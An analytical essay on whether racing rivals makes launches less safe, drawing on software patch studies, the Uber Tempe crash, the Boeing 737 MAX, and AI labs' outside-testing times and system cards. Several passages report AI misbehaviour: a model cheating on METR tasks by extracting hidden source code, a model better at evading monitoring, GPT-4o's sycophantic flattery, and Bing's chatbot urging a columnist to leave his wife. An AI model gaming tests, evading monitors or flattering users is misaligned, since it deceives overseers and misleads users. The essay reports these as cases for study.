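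This second effect suggests that competition for customers is only part of the explanation. When one company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw, then attack products that still have it. This puts slower companies in more danger, whether or not they compete with the first. A flaw that many products share may also be more serious or get more publicity, and companies might fix it quickly for those reasons alone.

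The study measures repair after release, so it can't show whether competition led the companies to release products with fewer flaws. In the model presented in *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), the company that offers customers more value releases its product earlier, with more bugs, but also invests more in patches. Its customers can be better off overall if they get the product sooner and the bugs do little damage before the company fixes them.

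Competition doesn't reliably speed up repairs, even within software. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found that makers of web browsers, which are free to use and earn money from advertising, released security patches faster when a few companies held more of the market. A company with more users may have more to lose from an attack, or more money to spend on security.

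### When speed and safety conflict

Together, the studies suggest that haste is more likely to reduce safety under three conditions. The first is that buyers can't easily see the flaws, so a careless firm doesn't lose sales to a careful one. The second is that being first brings a large reward, which gives firms a reason to hurry. The third is that repair after release is slow or expensive, so early mistakes do lasting damage. The work on proteins meets the last two, although the penalty for coming second was modest, and still enough to hurry people. Drug reviews meet the first and third, and the hurry came from deadlines instead of a prize. Publicly known software flaws meet none of the three strongly, and competition seems to have helped.

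All of this assumes that extra time would improve the product. Hill and Stein point out that if quality came from unpredictable breakthroughs instead of steady work, a shorter project might be no worse. Testing an AI system is mostly steady work, since testers who try more attacks usually find more faults. They will probably find fewer with each additional week, though.

The conditions apply to three kinds of AI product to different degrees:

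| Product | Flaws are hard for buyers to see | Being first pays | Repair is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | For some flaws | A little | Usually not |
| Personal agent | For most security flaws | More, if users find it hard to switch | Often, because its actions may be permanent |
| Model with dangerous abilities | Almost always | Possibly a great deal | Yes, and sometimes impossible |

Haste probably does the least damage with chatbots, especially to ordinary accuracy. Users can often spot a poor answer and try a rival's chatbot within minutes, and the company can change how its chatbot behaves for everyone at once, without asking customers to install anything. Haste can do much more damage when the harm builds up slowly, as the families suing Character.AI alleged it had. A lonely teenager can't easily judge whether months of conversation are hurting them, and a later update can't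 undo that harm.

The danger from a highly capable model falls largely on people who never chose to use it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers, while the criminal may regard the model as an excellent product. A lab therefore loses few customers over weak safeguards. It can block users or withdraw the model, but it can't take back instructions that someone has saved or copies of the model that people have downloaded. The benefit of being first is harder to judge. It could be very large if a lab expects the next system to settle the race, but a lead of a few weeks in selling access may be worth much less. Labs also designed their most formal release gates for these dangers, which should offset some of the pressure to hurry.

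Personal agents have weaker protection. A user will notice hundreds of unwanted messages, but probably won't notice that a malicious email could make the agent reveal private files until someone sends one. The company can correct the agent's software quickly, but it can't recall the files or reverse every payment. Being first to release an agent may also bring a larger reward than being first with a chatbot, because users find it harder to leave an agent once it's connected to their accounts. Most harm of this kind would fall far below the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, so the decision to delay a launch would depend more on the company's ordinary product checks.

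## Launch races before AI

Statistical studies of haste cover thousands of decisions, so they can't show why a particular manager dropped a particular check. After a fatal accident, investigators sometimes can, because courts and governments make companies hand over emails, test records and meeting notes. To judge how far a race explains a failure, it helps to know who the rival was, what date was at stake, which check the company cut, whether that cut caused the harm, and whether the company would have cut the check without a rival.

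### Uber buys Otto

Uber's self-driving car programme is the closest parallel to the competition for AI engineers, because Uber bought a start-up for its people. Google had started a self-driving car project in 2009, which it later turned into a separate company, Waymo. Uber made its interest public in 2015 by hiring about 40 researchers and scientists from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, according to ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*. Uber spent heavily on drivers' pay. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called the race to sell self-driving technology an existential threat to the business, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Demotes Man at Center of Waymo Self-Driving Car Lawsuit*.

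In September 2015 John Bares, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, wrote in his notes on a conference call of "increasing pressure" to make up Google's seven-year head start and deploy 100,000 driverless cars in 2020, according to trial evidence described in Naked Security's *Uber and Waymo clash in court over driverless technology*. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, was unhappy with the Carnegie Mellon group's progress, and the next month he approached Anthony Levandowski, who had led Google's project. Levandowski left Google in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber signed a term sheet to buy Otto in February and completed the purchase in August, according to the Department of Justice, which later indicted Levandowski over files he took from Google. He pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret and received a presidential pardon in 2021.

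Uber agreed to buy Otto for about 12 million Uber shares, then worth about $566 million, plus $100,000 in cash, probably for each of Otto's 90-odd employees, according to IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap*. Reporters put the price at $680 million. Uber told the court that it had bought "talent, not technology", so by its own account this was an acquihire. Otto's team would get the shares only if it met performance milestones, according to *Last Otto Co-Founder Leaves Uber After Contentious Acquisition* (Gurman and Newcomer, 2018). If the milestones rewarded quick technical progress, the deal gave the team a financial reason to hurry.

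Levandowski told Kalanick that they should find a way to "take all the shortcuts we can find", in a text message that Waymo's lawyers produced in court, according to CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*. He may have meant engineering shortcuts, not safety ones. But in December 2016, with Levandowski in charge of the unit, Uber put 16 self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit that California's motor vehicle department said it needed. One ran a red light on the first day. Someone at Otto's headquarters had been handing out orange stickers that said "Safety third", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Jalopnik's *'Safety Third' Is The Running Joke At Uber's Self-Driving Car Unit*.

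### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

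The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change it disregarded her previous positions, so it never identified that she was crossing. Its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. By then a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before the impact.

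Uber had given up three protections that might have saved Herzberg:

| Protection | Uber's reason for giving it up | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic braking | Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes couldn't choose between two sets of commands | In Volvo's simulations the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three |
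| Immediate hard braking by Uber's software | False alarms might have made the car brake violently for nothing | The software's maximum braking, for the last 1.2 seconds, could have taken almost 19 mph off the speed (the car hit her at 39 mph) |
| A second operator in the car | Uber could run more test cars with the same staff | A colleague might have seen Herzberg, or objected to the phone, but nobody can test this |

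The evidence of a causal link to the crash is strongest for the disabling of Volvo's braking system, although the simulations assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Uber turned that system off for a technical reason, which at first makes it seem a poor example of haste. Removing the second operator, in September and October 2017, doubled the miles that Uber could log with one pair of drivers, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. That clearly sped up testing, but its effect on the crash is a guess. The second operator's main job had been to make notes on a laptop, so that person might not have been looking at the road either.

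Uber's response to the crash strengthens the case that it had rushed. It stopped testing its cars in autonomous mode on public roads for nine months, and in that time its engineers moved their radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should control the brakes. The conflict that had justified turning off Volvo's braking could therefore be solved in less than a year, but Uber had chosen to test on public roads without waiting for the solution.

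The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision as contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of road testing. Uber relied on one operator to monitor the car alone, although people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them.

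Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager who worked on Uber's self-driving trucks, emailed senior colleagues that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). The NTSB lists only 37 crashes and incidents in the previous eighteen months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. But its list covers only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may have been counting minor scrapes too. He also proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, 2018, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*), so the decision to remove that person was questioned before the crash.

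### Which deadline mattered

Uber's self-driving cars were far behind Waymo's. According to New York Times figures reported by 12 News, Uber's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's were driving about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The roads were different and the companies may have counted interventions differently, but those differences could not explain a ratio of more than 400. Uber still wanted approval by the end of 2018 to start testing a passenger service in Arizona, so it needed its cars to cover more miles.

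Uber's managers also had a nearer date to prepare for, which had little to do with Waymo. In about April 2018, they planned to take Dara Khosrowshahi, who had succeeded Kalanick after his resignation in June 2017, for a ride in a self-driving car. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving unit, which was losing $100 million to $200 million a quarter. Employees said that the unit had switched off emergency braking partly to make the ride impressive, according to Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*. Uber gave the investigators technical explanations, and both accounts could be true. Half a dozen employees also said that the unit's head wanted to show Khosrowshahi a high mileage, according to Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*. One former driver recalled being told in December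 2017 to avoid stopping even to use the toilet.

Uber's self-driving project was losing money and its new boss, Khosrowshahi, might have closed it, so its managers would probably have been under some of this pressure even without a competitor. But he was deciding whether Uber should own the technology or get it from someone else, partly because others were so far ahead. The managers in Arizona and Pittsburgh seem to have seen Waymo's lead as a threat to their budget.

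### Levandowski's share of the blame

The dates don't fit an account in which Levandowski's reckless habits caused the fatal crash. He gave up control of the unit on 27 April 2017 because of Waymo's lawsuit, according to Fox Business' *Uber's Self-Driving Car Chief Steps Aside During Spat With Alphabet*. On 30 May Uber dismissed him for refusing to cooperate with a court order to hand over evidence, as Fortune (2017) reported. Uber removed the second operator about four months after that, and the crash happened almost ten months after his dismissal. His successor, Eric Meyhofer, had come to Uber with the Carnegie Mellon group, not from Otto, according to Robohub's *Uber regrouping after Levandowski firing* (2017).

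Levandowski's habits may have persisted at Uber after he left, since two of Otto's four founders stayed into 2018, as presumably did some of the people with the stickers. But Bares wrote his notes about pressure to catch Google before Kalanick had approached Levandowski, and Uber had become known for offering rides in cities whose regulators hadn't agreed to it. Uber's managers therefore seem to have already decided to go faster when they hired an engineer who suited them. The San Francisco launch is the best evidence of Levandowski's own influence, but Kalanick might have done the same without him.

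Uber bought Otto to close the gap with Waymo, but the purchase may have added to the pressure by setting Uber back. The lawsuit stalled Uber's work and drove engineers away, according to IEEE Spectrum, and Uber settled it by giving Waymo shares worth $245 million. Uber's own lawyer told the jury that the company had nothing to show for hiring Levandowski except the lawsuit. If that was even roughly true, the hire left Uber further behind, with less time to meet its targets. Nobody has shown that this delay led to the single operator or the disabled brakes. But if the deal did fail, the delay is a more plausible link between the acquisition and the crash than Levandowski's personal carelessness.

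### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. It also ordered 200 from Boeing, but half of those were to be 737s with new engines, a model that Boeing hadn't yet decided to build. Boeing's board approved the model, the 737 MAX, about six weeks later.

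The larger engines had to sit further forward on the wing, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 less than five months later. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

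Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need expensive simulator training for the MAX. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. MCAS put the promise at risk because pilots might need training on an unfamiliar system. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed.

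The main public account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which has a section on competitive pressure. It quotes whistleblowers on the rush, and it describes schedule pressure on the programme as "visible to all Boeing employees", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic committee staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan.

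In the House Democrats' report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, production pressure is one of five main factors, along with faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The investigators also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. They wrote that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure", as quoted in Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020).

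One episode supports those who think design and regulation matter more than the schedule. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. The FAA didn't certify the aircraft until March 2017, so Boeing had more than four years to act on the test. It could have made MCAS compare the aircraft's two sensors, as it did after the crashes.

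Airbus's lead therefore seems to have caused harm more by influencing what Boeing built and promised than by shortening the tests. Without the A320neo, Boeing might well have designed a new aircraft that didn't need MCAS, or had less reason to keep pilots' training so short. That makes the race a distant cause of the crashes, since Boeing or the FAA could have made several later decisions differently. Airbus was in the same race and delivered the first A320neo in January 2016, and none had crashed for a comparable reason by the time of the House report. However, its engineers could fit the larger engines more easily because the A320 stands higher off the ground.

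After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer more than fifteen further fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. Boeing told pilots about the system, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor MCAS was using, but by then they were flying too fast to raise the nose by hand. Telling pilots sooner might have saved the Lion Air flight, but a safer design or an earlier grounding would have protected the Ethiopian flight more reliably.

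### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Press accounts explain the Galaxy Note 7's failure simply as the result of Samsung racing Apple. Samsung put the phone on sale on 19 August 2016, four weeks before the iPhone 7, and recalled 2.5 million units in September after batteries caught fire. Some of the replacements caught fire too, and Samsung discontinued the model in October. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Samsung's managers had heard the next iPhone would be dull and had pushed their suppliers to meet tight deadlines.

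Samsung's inquiry, which tested about 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, reached narrower conclusions in January 2017. In batteries from the first supplier, the casing left too little room, which bent the electrodes at one corner. In batteries from the second supplier, badly finished welds could pierce the layer separating the electrodes. Samsung then introduced new battery checks, including X-rays, so its old ones had evidently been too weak. The inquiry explained why the batteries failed but did not establish whether a deadline was the reason nobody noticed the defects.

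The launch dates only modestly support the press theory that Samsung rushed the Note 7 to compete with Apple. Samsung unveiled the phone about ten days earlier in August than the previous year's model, but put it on sale on almost the same date. A rush is more plausible for the replacement phones. The Wall Street Journal reported that the second supplier's welding trouble arose as it rapidly increased production to supply them. If so, the deadline came from the recall, not from Apple.

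### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2002 Microsoft put security ahead of new features, the opposite of what a simple theory of races predicts. The previous summer and autumn two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread through its web-server software, and the research firm Gartner had advised companies hit by both to look at alternatives. In January Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, sent all staff a memo telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. In February the Windows division stopped writing new features. About 8,500 people took security training, then searched existing code for flaws and considered how an attacker might use each part of the system. Managers had planned for about a month, but the work took about two. Microsoft put the cost at $100 million.

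Microsoft had rivals, especially in servers, where Linux was free and growing. But Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, and few customers could replace it during a two-month delay. Microsoft had also released Windows XP the previous October, so its next big product was a version for servers, whose buyers cared more about reliability than about getting it by Christmas. And Gates had the authority to halt the work of thousands of engineers, which the head of a single team would not have had.

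The worms had also given customers a reason to buy from someone else. Competition helped bring about the halt because customers could see the security flaws, or at least the damage. Passengers of Uber and the airlines had no comparable way to judge the software they were trusting.

Enough years have passed to check the results of Microsoft's halt, which isn't yet possible for the pauses that AI labs announced in 2026. Microsoft released Windows Server 2003 in April 2003, well behind its original schedule. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, later counted 24 serious security bulletins for it in its first year or so, against 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period. However, the count comes from the company's own staff, and the number of bulletins also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Thousands of engineers had spent weeks of the halt looking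 for mistakes, but they missed one of exactly the sort they were looking for, which was present in both older versions of Windows and the new system and which the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003.

Microsoft eventually made such reviews a routine part of developing its software. That may have mattered more than the halt, since a company can't stop work for two months before every release.

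### The launches nobody investigates

The Uber, Boeing and Samsung cases are well known because something went badly wrong. Nobody investigates a rushed product that worked, so a collection of famous disasters will make racing look dangerous whether or not it is.

Counting the disasters that followed a race does not show whether racing made launches riskier unless we also know what share of all launches took place in a race. In a competitive industry, that share may be very high. Suppose an industry makes 1,000 launches, 800 of them in a race, and 2 per cent of launches end in disaster whether or not there is a race. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that 16 out of 20 had followed a race, and might well blame racing, though it made no difference. If racing had doubled the risk, from 1 to 2 per cent, the historian would have found 16 out of 18. With so few cases, nobody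 could reliably tell 80 per cent from 89 per cent.

Investigations also produce far more evidence of pressure at the firms that fail. Airbus's engineers presumably complained about their schedule between 2010 and 2016 too, but no congressional committee has published their emails. Levandowski's message about shortcuts became public more than a month before the crash because Waymo had sued Uber, and without the lawsuit Uber's managers would look a little more careful. The evidence on Microsoft's halt has the reverse problem. People at Microsoft were glad to write about the halt because it had gone fairly well, and a firm that stopped for security and then lost its market would have had less reason to write about it.

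The case histories are still useful. Uber's radar shows how a company in a hurry can treat a solvable problem as a fixed limit, and it would show this even if most hurried companies caused no harm. But the cases can't show how often haste leads to harm. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before one of them killed Herzberg, and for about five months of that time each car had a single operator. If Uber had ended its tests in February 2018, its managers could have called removing the second operator a sensible saving, and few people would have had reason to disagree.

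## Testing time and published safety reports at AI launches

Outsiders have rarely seen a lab's internal records of a launch, so they must judge from other evidence whether pressure from rivals reduces testing and whether less testing leads to more harm. That evidence includes labs' system cards, outside testers' reports, and what staff tell reporters, usually anonymously, along with the company's response. These sources often conflict, sometimes because they describe different tests.

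### Bing, Bard and GPT-4o

ChatGPT's success set off a launch race within about two months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft unveiled a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology for its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". A week later, Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

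Microsoft had some warning in November 2022, when a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a test version was rude. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review new uses of OpenAI's models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand. The tests began before Google announced its rival chatbot, Bard, so a race with it can't easily explain them.

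Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, having refused to release a similar chatbot before ChatGPT's success. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against the launch, and that their director, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation from their document. Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether it went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes in the document and added risks to it.

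OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the date. One source said colleagues had planned the launch party "before knowing if it was safe to launch", a remark repeated in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to finish the tests.

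But OpenAI's system card describes outsiders attacking versions of GPT-4o starting in early March, about ten weeks before the launch, according to the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Both accounts can be true if outsiders had weeks with early versions while staff had days to run the tests for catastrophic risks.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o to market. OpenAI denied responsibility. Even if the launch was rushed, it is hard to show that the rush contributed to his death, because the tests that staff described as squeezed dealt with dangers such as biological weapons. Longer tests of the same kind probably wouldn't have examined how the model behaved over months of conversation with a distressed teenager.

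### The Financial Times report on o3

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days to test its models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model OpenAI hadn't yet released. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

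Critics also complained that OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models trained further for misuse, to see how much help a determined criminal could get, but had done so only with older, weaker models. They objected, too, that it tested checkpoints, which are versions saved before a model is finished. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests quicker and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

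OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 15 days to test it according to the system card, and "only three weeks" by its own account. Both figures are longer than the few days that other testers described. The six months cited for GPT-4 covered more than testing. OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022 and spent the time before its release in March 2023 on safety training and other improvements as well as tests. miclchen found no published figure for how long outsiders had access to it. The newspaper therefore compared the whole period of preparation for GPT-4 with the time given to the o3 testers who had the least. Testing time had probably still fallen, since OpenAI defended its shorter tests instead of denying them.

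OpenAI's defence of automation is partly convincing, because automated tests can run in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time automatically searching for prompts that would defeat the safeguards of the model, which was released in July 2026. This would take one chip about 80 years, but 10,000 chips working at once could do it in about three days.

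However, automated searches save less time when nobody yet knows what to look for. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with methods they already have, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. GPT-4's testers may have needed two months because they were inventing their methods as they went.

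### How long outside testers have had

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most tests of serious risks. No launch in the table below clearly met that minimum.

| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
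| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
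| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days |

All but the last row come from miclchen, who had an AI model compile the list and then spot-checked it. The list leaves out launches with no published testing time, so the shortest times may be missing.

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks in the year to August 2025, the opposite of the trend in the Financial Times report. Meta was hiring researchers away from OpenAI that summer, yet GPT-5 had the longest documented period of outside testing up to then. It would probably have had less outside testing than earlier models if poaching by a follower quickly led the leader to cut its tests. GPT-5 is only one launch, though, and OpenAI may have shortened tests that outsiders couldn't see.

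At Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, the British institute's testing time fell from about a week to three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken a long time to develop. This is the table's clearest documented case of a test that wasn't completed before a launch. The published record doesn't show whether a rival's plans influenced the launch date.

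SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for more than twice as long as it had spent testing GPT-5.5 seven months earlier. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. This gave it 15 working days, still fewer than the European minimum. SecureBio had only the last week to work with the updated versions that OpenAI was preparing to launch.

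Those first findings included a serious fault. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help evade the screening that companies making DNA to order use to catch requests for dangerous sequences. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, earlier models had refused every request in this test, but the new one refused only 2.1 per cent. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

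This is direct evidence that testing can catch a fault before release. The public was less exposed than the 2.1 per cent suggests, because the filters blocked every request in the versions with OpenAI's full safeguards. The model's own refusals matter when somebody gets round the filters or when OpenAI turns the filters off for a trusted customer. SecureBio found the fault within four days because it already had the test and earlier models' results to compare against, and a new kind of fault might have taken much longer.

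Extra testing time doesn't solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks could get, in hours of skilled human work, before GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. It also wanted to know whether models were learning to hide misconduct from OpenAI's monitoring, but thought this was impossible to check without deep access to the company's internal systems.

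Labs have reasons besides haste to limit how long outsiders can test a model. Staff have to supervise the work, and the model may change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer apply to the version the lab releases. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who work for several labs could carry tacit knowledge between them, much as engineers do when they change jobs. A lab that worries about losing secrets through its engineers may therefore also restrict outside testers.

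### Late and missing system cards

It is easier to check when a lab published its system card than how long it tested.

| Model | Launch | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024, after 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental release | Mid-April 2025, after about three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Late August 2025, after about six weeks |
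| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Same day |

The companies gave different explanations for launching models without safety reports in 2025. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental and that it had already tested the model. The model's first safety report, called a model card, was about six pages long. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI had published no results at the time.

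A missing safety report makes it hard to check a lab's claims about its testing. It doesn't prove that the lab skipped its tests, but a lab that is behind on its reports may be behind on testing too. The labs also had other reasons to delay reports, since poor results could embarrass a company even if it had taken all the time it needed for testing.

OpenAI published its GPT-5.2 system card on time during an openly declared race. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out about ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for its release that week. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the model's safety measures as "largely the same"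 as those for earlier models in the series. The card's timing shows that a race doesn't necessarily delay safety reports, but it doesn't show whether this race shortened the tests.

In the memo, Altman also postponed work on advertising and some AI agents so that staff could improve the main product. A lab under pressure may therefore launch fewer products, and the products it postpones get more time.

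OpenAI has since released its main cards with the models, and they are long. The contents list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches page 71 before the chapter on dangerous abilities, while the whole 2023 card for GPT-4 ran to about 60 pages. Length is a crude measure, but OpenAI also includes unflattering results in the newer cards. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI discloses in the GPT-6.2 card that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some kinds of monitoring. He credited the company with reporting such results plainly, but doubted that its safeguards would be enough when they mattered most.

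### The case for early release

Some faults are too rare for a team of testers to find reliably. Suppose an assistant does something harmful in one conversation in 100,000. Fifty testers who each hold 1,000 conversations have only about a 39 per cent chance of seeing the fault. A limited preview with a million conversations should produce about ten cases, enough for the lab to notice and investigate. After a full release, 500 million conversations would produce about 5,000. A preview can therefore give the lab most of the information it would get from a full release while causing a small fraction of the harm.

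Once the lab has a fix, it can usually change the product for everyone within hours. Microsoft first opened Bing's chatbot to people on a waiting list. Ten days after unveiling it, the company limited each conversation to five questions because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones. OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and loosens them as it learns from use. At launch, its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but they also caused honest users some inconvenience.

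Labs can now learn something about how a model will behave in real use before releasing it. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed real conversations from the previous model and had the new one write the last reply. From the results, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When it checked the method against actual use of the previous model, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. This weakens the case for releasing a chatbot early. The method helps less with a personal agent, because replaying a week of emails and payments can't fully show how other people would have responded to the new agent's actions.

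A GPT-4o update in April 2025 tested the case for early release. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, partly by rewarding answers that users gave a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, as defenders of early release recommend, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well in automated tests, though none measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trials over those testers.

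The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. This quick repair is consistent with the defence. But the fault had also spread quickly, to a product with 500 million weekly users, and the fix couldn't reverse decisions people had made on the model's advice.

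The small trial failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial of the same kind would have had the same weakness. Early use reveals faults that annoy users more readily than faults that please them. It also reveals little about dangers to people who do not use the model, since a criminal who finds a way to misuse it has no reason to tell the lab.

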